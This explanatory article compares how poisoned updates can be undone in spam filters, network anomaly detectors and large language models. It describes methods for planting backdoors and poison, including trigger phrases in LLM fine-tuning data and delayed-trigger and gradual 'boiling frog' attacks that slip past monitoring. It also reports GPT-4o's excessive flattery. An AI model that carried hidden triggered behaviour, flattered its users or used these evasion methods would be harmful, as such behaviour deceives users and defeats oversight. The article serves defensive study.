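# Undoing poisoned updates: spam filters compared with large language models

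## What a poisoned update is and the ways to undo one

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds chosen examples, or puts false labels on genuine ones, so that the trained system misbehaves. Most systems in service get regular updates, and a poisoned update is a new version trained partly on such data. How hard it is to undo depends a good deal on how the operator makes the next version.

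Suppose a company's IT department rebuilds its mail filter every Monday from the past four weeks of mail. An attacker sends a batch of junk messages full of ordinary business vocabulary. The messages are filed as spam, and from the next Monday the filter blocks real invoices. A month later, the attack messages are too old to be in the training mail, so the newly built filter lets invoices through again, even if nobody worked out what went wrong.

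Suppose the developer of a language model, a program that generates text, adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) every month, starting from last month's. In March, a few hundred bad examples get into the training set. In April, the developer deletes them and trains on clean data, but starts from the March weights, which the bad examples have already changed. Deleting the examples does not reverse that change, so the misbehaviour fades only if the April training happens to weaken it.

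Attacks of this kind are older than language models. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known one, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Later targets include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after less than a day on Twitter in 2016, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In both cases the attackers prepared their poison after the system's release and relied on its continuous updates to absorb it. Attackers do not always need to write new content. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how spammers report spam as "not spam", which puts a false label on a real message.

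### Visible harm and hidden harm

Blocked invoices are at least easy to notice. NIST calls attacks that degrade a system's overall performance "availability poisoning" and notes that standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal them. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attack of this type in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. It made the open-source filter SpamBayes block legitimate email, known as ham.

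A backdoor is harder to spot because it is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A developer trains a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker then takes a fraction of the training examples, puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question, and changes the target answer to the one the user suggested. After training, the model still answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito.

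Khilar measures such a model in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoored behaviour, and it is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which was about 0.88 for Khilar's models. A stealthy backdoor does not change clean accuracy, so an owner who tests only ordinary questions finds nothing wrong. Guessing the trigger phrase is also impractical. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the four-token phrase "Quartz ledger:" is one of about six billion billion possible four-token strings. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that capability tests on clean inputs also missed the poison in agents (models that act through software tools), because it did not reduce their capability.

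Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write the attack success rate of a model π as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x\oplus\delta)=a^*]\big]$$

Here x is an ordinary input, x ⊕ δ is the same input with the trigger δ inserted, and a* is the behaviour the attacker wants. The inner bracket equals 1 when the model produces that behaviour and 0 otherwise, and the expectation averages over inputs. The same calculation without the trigger gives a false triggering rate.

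A poisoned behaviour is persistent if it survives later training on clean data. Zhan and colleagues test for persistence by measuring the attack success rate again after each later stage of training. A high initial rate does not reliably predict the later ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that its backdoors did not survive the training that followed, whereas those that Hubinger and colleagues put into a Claude model for *Sleeper Agents* (2024) did. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) therefore lists each attack's success rate separately from whether anyone tested the attack against further training.

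Poisoning can also harm a filter without users noticing. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) imagine a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends innocuous mail with the same words in another order, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that scores words one at a time cannot tell the two messages apart, so training on the innocuous one makes it more likely to let the pitch through. No one's mail goes missing in the meantime, so users have little reason to suspect a problem. Barreno and colleagues think undetected failure may be the greater risk, since users who notice a failure can at least abandon the filter.

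### How each system gets its next version

SpamBayes is at bottom a table of word counts. For each word it holds the number of spam messages and the number of ham messages that contain the word, together with the total number of each kind. Let s be the share of all spam messages that contain the word, and h the share of all ham messages that do. The raw spam score of the word, before some smoothing, is then

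$$\text{score}=\frac{s}{s+h}$$

Suppose the training mail consists of 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, and "invoice" occurs in 20 of the spam and 180 of the ham. The word's spam score is 0.10. An attacker then adds 100 spam messages containing the word, raising its score to 0.38. Removing those 100 messages and recounting returns the score to exactly 0.10.

Someone or something still has to remove the poisoned messages, though. Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains SpamBayes periodically, for example weekly, and do not tie their attack to any particular procedure. Barreno and colleagues allow for retraining on "some or all" of the accumulated data. If the operator keeps all of it, the poison stays in the data and is only diluted. With ten times as much clean mail, "invoice" falls to 0.14 and then slowly approaches 0.10.

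A sliding window, which means training each new version only on data from a recent fixed period, removes the poison altogether. Google's classifier for phishing pages worked this way around 2010. It was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of page features, and Google trained a new version every day on a sample of web addresses from the previous three months.

Other filters never retrain from scratch. The manual for *sa-learn*, the training tool for SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, describes a single database to which the user keeps adding mail. When the database grows past a limit, 150,000 tokens by default, the filter removes the words that have gone longest without appearing in any message, regardless of the age of the messages it learned them from. An odd string from an old attack will therefore be removed, but "invoice", which appears in somebody's mail every day,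 will keep its inflated spam count.

A language model is trained in several rounds, all on the same set of weights. Pretraining, the largest round, adjusts the weights to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two of its steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

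Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A training example changes many weights slightly, by amounts that depend on all the earlier examples. There is no table of counts that keeps one example's contribution separate from the rest.

The chain can run through more than one company. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software firm Cursor built a coding model from another developer's finished model, Kimi K2.5, through further pretraining on code, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Cursor also keeps training Composer while customers use it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they collect users' reactions to the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), turn them into rewards, adjust the weights and deploy the result, as often as every five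 hours.

Continued training starts from an existing model's weights and changes them further. Retraining from scratch builds a new model from data without reusing the old model's weights or counts. Many real updates fall between the two. According to OpenAI, each update to GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT, involved new post-training from a pretrained base. If so, poison in one update's fine-tuning data would not pass to the next update through the weights. It could still return if the developer reused the data or if the poisoned version wrote some of the next version's training responses.

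### Five ways to undo an update

The easiest remedy is to wait for the data to expire. If the operator rebuilds on a sliding window, this works even when nobody knows that an attack took place, provided that the attacker has stopped. However, an old version may help to label the new data and pass on its errors. Google's phishing classifier got its training labels from a blacklist that the classifier itself had largely generated, and Google (2010) addressed the worry that it would keep learning from its own mistakes. The company answered that mistakes were few, that staff corrected them when users reported them, and that the learning algorithm could tolerate a few temporary errors. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but less so about errors that an attacker plants in bulk or that no user would think to report.

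Retraining from scratch without the poison is the most thorough repair, but the operator must know which data to leave out. Retraining a word-count filter takes little work. A SpamAssassin user can clear the database and train it again on sorted mail, ideally at least 1,000 messages each of spam and ham. The developer of a language model has to repeat the stage at which the poison entered and every stage after it. If the poison entered during pretraining, the developer has to pay for the largest part of the training again.

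Rollback puts an earlier saved version back into service. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model was excessively flattering, though no attacker was involved. The operator must detect the harm and know when it began, because any version saved after that date also contains the poison. Rollback also leaves the training data unchanged, so the next update can bring the problem back.

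Developers often train a model further on clean data to adapt it to a new task, and the same process can help repair a poisoned model. To use it for repair, they need to know only that harm exists. It is well suited to visible harm. For example, training a spam filter on more legitimate mail containing "invoice" lowers that word's spam score. It is less suited to removing a backdoor, because clean examples don't contain the trigger and so do little to directly change how the model responds to it.

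Clean training can even strengthen a planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of Claude Haiku 4.5 planted a habit of calling an "oracle". The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on clean data. It almost never called the oracle early in this training, but the rate of calls later rose sharply in all three runs, along with accuracy on the task. If the calls raised the accuracy, the reward was reinforcing the planted habit.

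Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used, which requires the operator to know which data to target. In SpamAssassin, the operator runs one command, `--forget`, on the offending messages. The filter keeps a record of how it learned each message and can reverse the entry, though the manual calls the command "a bit of a hammer". A language model has no such record. The developer has to alter the weights until the model resembles one that never had the data, then find a way to check that it does, which is difficult when the poisoned behaviour appears only after a phrase the developer doesn't know.

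Finding the data responsible is a separate research problem, which NIST calls poison forensics. After someone detects an attack on a deployed system, an investigator traces the misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it.

Comparing SpamBayes, rebuilt weekly, with Composer, updated every five hours, cannot show whether filters recover from poison better than language models, because the two cases also differ in the starting point of each new version. Other systems combine these factors differently. SpamAssassin is a filter that adds new training to what it has already learned, while GPT-4o, by OpenAI's account, was a language model whose post-training began afresh with each update. It remains unclear whether poison persists because the system is a language model or because its operator trains onward from the old version instead of rebuilding from scratch.

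## SpamBayes: poison that leaves when the training mail is replaced

SpamBayes uses the same method whether its owner trains it on the past month of mail or on every message since installation. Researchers can therefore change only the choice of training mail and measure how much of the poison's persistence comes from it.

Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, chose SpamBayes for their 2008 attack because it relied purely on machine learning and was popular, with over 700,000 downloads. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the attack, lists other filters that use the same learning algorithm, including BogoFilter and the one in Mozilla's Thunderbird email program.

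### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

In the scenario that Nelson and colleagues studied, an organisation runs one SpamBayes filter for all its users and regularly retrains it on the mail they receive. The attacker can send mail to these users but has no other access, and can write anything in the body of a message but not in its headers. Nelson and colleagues assumed that every attack message would enter the training set as spam. That label is correct because the messages are junk, and an employee sorting the training mail by hand would label them the same way.

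In a dictionary attack, the attacker fills each message with words that are likely to occur in legitimate mail. Training on these messages raises the spam score of every word in them. Adding another word does not weaken the effect on the words already there, so the ideal attack message would contain every word that could appear in the victim's mail.

Nobody can send such a message, so Nelson and colleagues approximated it with two word lists. One was the English dictionary from the spelling checker GNU Aspell, with 98,568 words. The other was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also included slang and common misspellings that people use in email.

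The mail came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 ham messages based on the email archive of the energy company Enron. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, and then again with attack messages added. They compared how the two resulting filters classified ham that neither had been trained on. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell attack did less damage. A simulation of the ideal attack soon caused the filter to label all ham as spam.

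Each attack message was very long, so the 1% figure understates the attack's size. In the Usenet attack, 204 messages (2% of the training set) contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined.

A focused attack needs much shorter messages because it aims to block one particular email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. When a rival's bid arrives, the filter has already learned to associate many of the bid's words with spam.

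To test this, Nelson and colleagues used an inbox of 5,000 messages and targeted 20 legitimate emails. They simulated an attacker who correctly guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, 300 attack messages changed the classification of 60% of the targets. (Nelson and colleagues describe 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed half the words, 100 attack messages caused the filter to misclassify the target 32% of the time.

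### How the score of one word rises and falls

The raw spam score of a word w is

$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)\,N_H}{N_S(w)\,N_H+N_H(w)\,N_S}$$

The training mail has N_H ham messages and N_S spam messages, of which N_H(w) ham messages and N_S(w) spam messages contain the word w. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N_H·N_S gives the simpler form s/(s + h) from the previous section. A word that is equally common in spam and ham scores 0.5.

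SpamBayes then moves the score towards a preset value, which matters mostly for words it has seen only a few times. To classify a message, it uses the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines these scores into a single number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message ham if that number is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

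Suppose a training window holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 20 of the ham and 2 of the spam. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word. Suppose also that the word is equally common in each later batch of clean mail. The table shows the word's unsmoothed score before the attack, after it, and under two ways of training afterwards.

| Training mail | Ham with the word | Spam with the word | All ham | All spam | Score |
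|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20 | 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.09 |
| With 101 attack messages | 20 | 103 | 5,000 | 5,101 | 0.83 |
| Sliding window, once the attack messages have left | 20 | 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.09 |
| All mail kept, after ten more clean batches | 220 | 123 | 55,000 | 55,101 | 0.36 |

With a sliding window, the score returns to exactly 0.09 if the word is as common in the new mail as in the old. In practice, its frequency would differ a little, so the score might be 0.08 or 0.10, but it would still be exactly the score the filter would have reached without the attack.

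If the filter keeps all its mail, the word's score recovers slowly. After two clean batches, the word still counts as evidence of spam. From the third batch to the seventh, its score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so SpamBayes ignores it. From the eighth onwards, it is weak evidence of ham, though it was strong evidence before the attack. The score takes about 450 clean batches to fall back to 0.10, or nearly nine years if each batch is a week's mail.

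The scores of rare words recover much less. For example, a customer's surname might occur in 2 of the 5,000 ham messages and in no spam. The attack raises its score from 0 to 0.98, and after ten more clean batches the score is still 0.82 because so little new ham contains the name. A dictionary attack raises the scores of thousands of uncommon words at once, including some that help identify legitimate messages.

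Nelson and colleagues measured the attack, but they did not train the poisoned filter on later mail or test what happened when the attack messages left the training set. The recovery follows from how SpamBayes calculates its scores.

SpamBayes can remove a message's effect on its counts exactly because each count is a sum over messages. A training message adds one to the total for its kind, spam or ham, and one to the count for each word it contains, whatever the filter has learned before. Subtracting the same amounts therefore leaves the counts as they would have been without the message, even if thousands of others arrived in the meantime. SpamBayes subtracts counts this way when a user recovers a message from the spam folder. *Dumping the db*, a post on the SpamBayes mailing list, explains that the database should end up as if the user had originally trained the message as ham.

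### What exact removal requires

*Training on unusual ham* (Meyer, 2006) explains that the word counts in the SpamBayes database do not show which messages they came from. The only safe way to prune the database is to remove whole messages, and an operator who has deleted the originals cannot do that.

Starting again is easy, however. According to SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009), most users keep a fair amount of spam in case they want to rebuild the filter, and some keep several thousand recent messages each of spam and ham. In the Microsoft Outlook version, they rebuild by ticking a box marked "Rebuild entire database". Even a user with no saved mail can recover quickly, since a new filter classifies most messages correctly after training on about 20 spam and 20 ham.

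Rollback is also simple for a word-count filter. SpamAssassin has a command that saves its database to a text file and another that restores it. Restoring a copy from before the attack removes the poison, along with everything the filter has learned since. The filter also periodically removes rarely seen words, but this can't replace a rollback because, according to the Apache SpamAssassin wiki, the most important words never leave the database.

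The new training mail also needs correct labels. Suppose the poisoned filter sorts the next window of mail and nobody checks the results. It files 36% of the ham as spam, including 7 of the 20 ham messages that contain the word in the table. The operator then trains a new filter on those labels. The attack messages are no longer in the training mail, but the word's score is 0.25 instead of 0.09 because the labels include the old filter's mistakes.

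SpamBayes users could make this mistake fairly easily. Its training web page ticks the ham or spam box for each message based on the filter's own classification and leaves the user to correct any errors. A user who corrects them all passes on no poison. SpamAssassin does not support training the word-count filter on its own classifications, because its developers' experiments strongly indicated that this works badly.

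A filter can recover fully but too late to prevent the harm. If a focused attack hides a competitor's bid until after the deadline, the competitor loses the contract, even though the filter may be back to normal a few weeks later.

### What a sliding window costs

A filter that trains only on recent mail loses older legitimate patterns along with old poison. For example, an accountant's reminders might arrive only in January. By the following January, a filter with a four-week training window has no record of them and classifies them as if they were new.

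It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The developers of SpamBayes tested expiry on real mail and got different results. Meyer (2004), in *Incremental testing*, found that dropping messages after 30 days worked better than keeping them. Meyer suspected that each big change in the volume of spam had brought a new type of spam, and that the filter adapted faster without the old examples. Some schemes that trained only on selected messages did slightly better than expiry.

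Popiel (2003), in *Semi-results for TOE, TOAE, and expiry*, tried a 120-day window, subtracting old messages without rebuilding the filter. When the filter trained on every message, this expiry made little difference. When it trained on almost every message, expiry made accuracy significantly worse after about 250 days. When the test ended at 418 days, the filter was unsure about roughly 3% of messages, compared with 1% without expiry. It had also accumulated more than 15 spam messages for each ham message, and Popiel thought this imbalance might be the cause. The tests were informal and Popiel called the results preliminary, but they suggest that a window's effect on accuracy depends on how the operator chooses the training mail.

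A learner that keeps all past data is also slower to adjust to legitimate changes, according to *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), which studies systems that learn what normal data looks like and flag exceptions. Some SpamBayes users had already come to the same view. In *train-to-exhaustion questions*, another post on the mailing list, Skip Montanaro describes the database as "a sliding window of messages" and not a record of everything received.

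A sliding window also does not protect against an attacker who keeps sending attack messages. In the worked example, the word's score stays at 0.83 as long as each window contains 101 of them. With a four-week window, that takes only about 25 messages a week.

A long mail history gives better protection against a late attack. The counts do not depend on the order in which messages arrive, so if the same 101 messages came after eleven clean batches, they would raise the word's score only from 0.09 to 0.36. A filter trained on all past mail is therefore hard to poison late but slow to recover from early poison. With a sliding window, an attack is equally strong whenever it comes, and its effect wears off within one window of the last attack message. The window works better against someone who attacks once and stops, but it works poorly against a patient attacker who can keep sending messages.

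### Testing each message before training on it

An operator facing a persistent attacker needs to keep the poison out of the training set. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how each message would affect the filter before the filter trains on it.

RONI randomly draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from mail the operator already has. It trains one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their mistakes on the 50 test messages. It repeats this with five random samples and averages the results. If adding the new message causes many more mistakes, RONI rejects the message.

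Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. It caught every attack message and flagged no ordinary spam. On average, each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between those numbers separates the two groups.

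That trial was small. In a larger one, RONI still rejected every dictionary attack message, but it also rejected about 3% of harmless mail. It also made training take roughly a hundred times as long, because the operator has to train several extra filters for every incoming message. This may be acceptable for a word-count filter, which trains very quickly.

RONI could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because a focused attack harms one future email that is not among the 50 test messages. RONI can only detect damage to mail that resembles what the operator already has.

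*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in malware detectors that keep training on newly collected files. Screening the incoming files with a group of similar models removed 95.6% of the heavily modified poison samples but kept only 84.5% of the clean data. The most damaging poison was much subtler and consisted of malicious files with only two entries added to the list of outside functions they use. These files harmed the detector only when they were falsely labelled "benign", whereas correctly labelled spam is enough to poison SpamBayes.

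Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poison in place and moving the thresholds that separate ham, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so they hoped new thresholds might still separate the two. With adjusted thresholds, the filter never classified ham as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail. Users would have kept most of their legitimate mail but would have had to sort the spam themselves.

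### Doubts about whether the attack was practical

Two years before the Berkeley attack, spam filter makers were arguing about whether poisoning worked. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that their opinions tended to follow their commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said attackers could poison word-count filters, while a company that sold a word-count filter said such tricks had little effect. Graham-Cumming, who worked on the word-count filter POPFile, reviewed the published tests and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

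Graham-Cumming also tested a new attack that flooded a filter with spam messages, each containing a single random eight-letter word in its body, to dilute the spam scores of all other words. The filter trained itself on every message according to its own classification. After 341,700 of these messages, it let through 101 of 3,417 real spam messages and became slightly better at recognising ham. An operator could defeat the attack by deleting rarely seen words from the database.

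The dictionary attack needed only 101 messages because it had a different aim, so these numbers are not evidence against it. Nelson and colleagues were trying to block legitimate mail, whereas Graham-Cumming was trying to get spam delivered. The closest precedent for the dictionary attack in Graham-Cumming's review is a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to spam. In one of their two tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

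Graham-Cumming recommended regular retraining, citing a finding that it stopped every type of attack tested "even when the retraining data had been poisoned". The finding comes from Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, which used messages labelled by Hotmail users. Lowd and Meek studied spammers who add legitimate-looking words to their spam to get it past an already trained filter. Their strongest attack got 87% of previously blocked spam past a word-count filter. They then retrained the filter on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the added words and was correctly labelled. The retrained filter blocked slightly more spam than it had before the attack.

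Lowd and Meek called these experiments preliminary, and the result does not carry over to the dictionary attack. Their retraining worked because the filter learned from the attack messages that the added words had become signs of spam. A dictionary attack exploits this kind of learning. If an operator retrains on all recent mail, including the attack messages, the new filter will be as badly poisoned as the old one. Retraining repairs the filter only once those messages are no longer in the training set.

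When the Berkeley paper appeared, Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, told the SpamBayes mailing list that it was very similar to the 2004 experiment, which Mason had co-written, but that Mason had not seen spammers use those attacks in the four years since. Mason still thought RONI might be worth implementing, and suggested limiting how many tokens a filter learns from any one message.

Such a limit would make dictionary attacks harder. At about nine characters a word, the Aspell list comes to nearly 900 kilobytes, and SpamAssassin's current training tool skips messages over 500 kilobytes by default. An attacker could split the list in two but would then have to send twice as many messages.

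Mason's observation is better evidence about dictionary attacks than about focused ones. Filter developers would find it hard to miss a flood of messages with tens of thousands of words each, but a few hundred short messages sent to one company to hide a rival's bid might never reach anyone looking for attacks.

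## Filters in service: false reports to Gmail and slow poisoning

As of 2008, Mason had not seen spammers use dictionary attacks. Ten years later, Google disclosed that spammers were regularly trying to poison Gmail's filter by a simpler method, reporting spam as "not spam" in bulk. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, described at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

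*The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's filter by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google uses clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Google uses them to keep a running count of good and bad mail from each sender, which it turns into a reputation score. Mail from senders with very low scores goes straight to the spam folder. Google also uses the clicks as labels when it trains its classification rules. A false "Not Spam" click could therefore quickly improve a spammer's reputation and also affect the next version of the rules.

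Many users rarely or never report anything, and many hardly ever open their spam folder, so there may be few honest reports to counter a few thousand fake accounts clicking "Not Spam". Spammers were already creating accounts by the thousand, sometimes by paying people to solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated sign-ups. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) contrast public webmail, where attackers can also be users, with SpamBayes, which served individuals and small organisations whose users had little reason to mislabel mail on purpose.

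Users can also add false labels by not reporting spam. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training set labeled as legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues say Google used several rules of thumb to reduce this problem when it selected training messages.

Bursztein does not say how many false reports reached the training data, whether more spam got through, or how long any effect lasted. The four attempts are therefore good evidence that attackers try this method, but not that it works. Gmail also combined several classifiers with its reputation system, so if spam got past one poisoned part, another might still have caught it.

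Each report comes from an account, which helps Google trace such an attack. If Google identifies the fake accounts, it can discard all their reports and retrain the filter. Finding the people behind the accounts is harder. Bursztein warns against assuming that whoever benefits is responsible, because attackers sometimes promote other people's legitimate content to hide their involvement.

### Three checks on a new version

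Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts each report 500 spam messages as legitimate. Without a cap, they add 500,000 false labels. With a cap of five reports per account, they add 5,000, and the attacker would need 100,000 accounts to reach 500,000. The operator can also give less weight to each further report from the same user. If a user's second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 500 reports count as about seven.

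A cap makes an attack more expensive but does not reveal it. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, so a well-funded attacker can buy more of both.

Before relying on a new classifier, the operator can also run it alongside the old one on the same live traffic and compare their outputs, which is called a "dark launch". If the new version would deliver a million messages that the old one blocks, staff can investigate before any user receives them. However, a difference does not show which version is right. Spam changes constantly, so a good update should disagree with the old version on some messages.

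Bursztein's other safeguard is a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify accurately before launch. The correct answers do not depend on the previous version, so this test can catch damage that has built up over many updates, but only if it affects the kinds of mail in the collection.

When an update fails the check, the operator only has to keep the current version in service. The poison is still in the training data, though, as it is after a rollback.

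### How Kaspersky poisoned its own filter

The security company Kaspersky tested its own defences against poisoning and published the results in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* It attacked DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious email until the company's main spam filter has newer rules to scan it with. DeepQuarantine examines only technical headers, such as the message's ID and the name of the sender's mail program, and learns from labels that the main filter produces automatically.

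The imagined attacker wants to delay a rival company's email, and so sends Kaspersky's customers obvious spam with headers that imitate the rival's. The main filter correctly labels it as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to treat the rival's headers as suspicious. Like the focused attack on SpamBayes, this attack requires no false labels.

In the first experiment, the poisoned emails had the rival's domain in their message IDs. DeepQuarantine developed a strong tendency to quarantine the rival's mail when these emails made up about 5% of the training sample. If the sample contained 100 million emails, the attacker would have to send 5 million, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect.

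The researchers then added a date to the message ID, as some mail programs do, and chose the day the new model would go into service. This date worked as a backdoor trigger. Poisoned emails making up only 0.1% of the sample, or 100,000 out of 100 million, were now enough.

Neither attack noticeably changed precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) or recall (the share of spam that the model flags). One likely reason is that the researchers poisoned the test sample in the same proportion as the training sample. A model that had learned to associate the rival's headers with spam would therefore have classified the poisoned test messages correctly. An operator who draws test mail from the same stream as training mail could unknowingly make the same mistake.

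A carefully checked, fixed test set avoids that problem, but Securelist questions how long such a set would stay current as email changes. The researchers preferred to compare each new model with the previous one. Standard statistical tests did not work well for this. On large samples, the tests showed significant differences even between two clean models. On small samples, they often missed the attack because the sample might contain none of the rival's mail.

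The researchers instead compared the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail, using the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They trained several models on clean data from different periods to learn how much clean models normally differ. The resulting test detected the poisoned models in most cases and raised no false alarms.

It failed when the researchers set the trigger date a year after release. Nothing unusual appeared in testing, and a dark launch would not have helped, because genuine mail with that date would not arrive for another year.

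A sliding window could stop this delayed attack even though the tests cannot detect it. If Kaspersky rebuilt the model from scratch every month on the past three months of mail, the poison would leave the training data about nine months before the trigger date. The attacker would have to keep sending poison for most of the year to maintain the backdoor, which would take more effort and give Kaspersky more chances to notice.

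### Poisoning a detector a little each week

A window gives less protection when the old version helps choose the new version's training data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed this in *ANTIDOTE* with a detector that monitors a large computer network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which data vary most. At each time t, it takes the traffic volumes on all the network's links, y(t), and splits them into two parts:

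$$y(t)=y_n(t)+y_a(t)$$

The part y_n follows the main patterns in the training data, and y_a is the remainder. The detector raises an alarm when the squared size of y_a exceeds a threshold.

Before flooding a route, the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along it to make traffic there vary more than usual. Because PCA captures the largest variations, the retrained detector treats large swings on that route as normal. More of a later flood then falls into y_n, and y_a may stay below the threshold.

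The researchers first tried this within a single week, using traffic from Abilene, a US research network. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods after training on clean traffic. The attacker, who knew only the current traffic where it entered the network, then added chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. After training on that week's traffic, the detector missed 28% of the floods.

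The slower version is called a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale that a frog will not notice water heating gradually. Each week, the operator retrains the detector from scratch on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything the old detector flagged. In the first week, the attacker adds so little chaff that most of it passes the detector and enters the training data. The next detector tolerates slightly more variation on that route, so the attacker can add slightly more chaff. The attacker repeats this each week, then stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

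Rubinstein and colleagues tested schedules in which the poisoning grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. According to Huang and colleagues, the two faster schedules substantially increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were stealthier. An earlier paper by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), reports that increasing traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection, compared with 24% for a single week with 10% extra traffic.

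Rubinstein and colleagues simulated the traffic for the multi-week results because normal traffic in six months of real Abilene data changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. The simulated weeks had a stable pattern, which they considered an easy case for the detector, so its failure is more striking. But the exact percentages may not hold on a real network, where the detector would have been unreliable even without an attacker.

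In this experiment, the detector's training data never went back more than a week, and each new version took nothing directly from the previous one. The poisoning still progressed because the previous version filtered the traffic used to train the next. Huang and colleagues note that this kind of influence is common.

An operator who compares each new version only with the last one may also miss a gradual attack, since each weekly change may look harmless. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested detectors of gradual drift in four simulated control tasks and found that detection rates fell sharply below a certain intensity of drift. In one task, Hopper, one level of drift made the controller fail within 25 steps, and no detector raised an alarm. A fixed test set that included floods on every route would be a better check against the attack on PCA, because it would measure the total change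 since the start.

Rubinstein and colleagues defended against poisoning by making the detector less sensitive to extreme data. Ordinary PCA measures variation by variance, which a few very large values can distort. Their replacement uses a measure based on medians. An attacker can push that measure arbitrarily far only by controlling half the data. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which performed about as well as the original on clean traffic.

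### How far a slow attack can go

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov calculate how far an attacker can move a simpler detector. The detector stores the average of n training examples and flags any new example farther than a fixed radius from that average. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious web request that lies just outside the radius. The best strategy is to keep adding examples at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that request, so that each one pulls the average a little closer to it.

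Let D be the distance the average has moved, measured in radii, and i the number of attack examples. If the detector keeps all its past data, then

$$D\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

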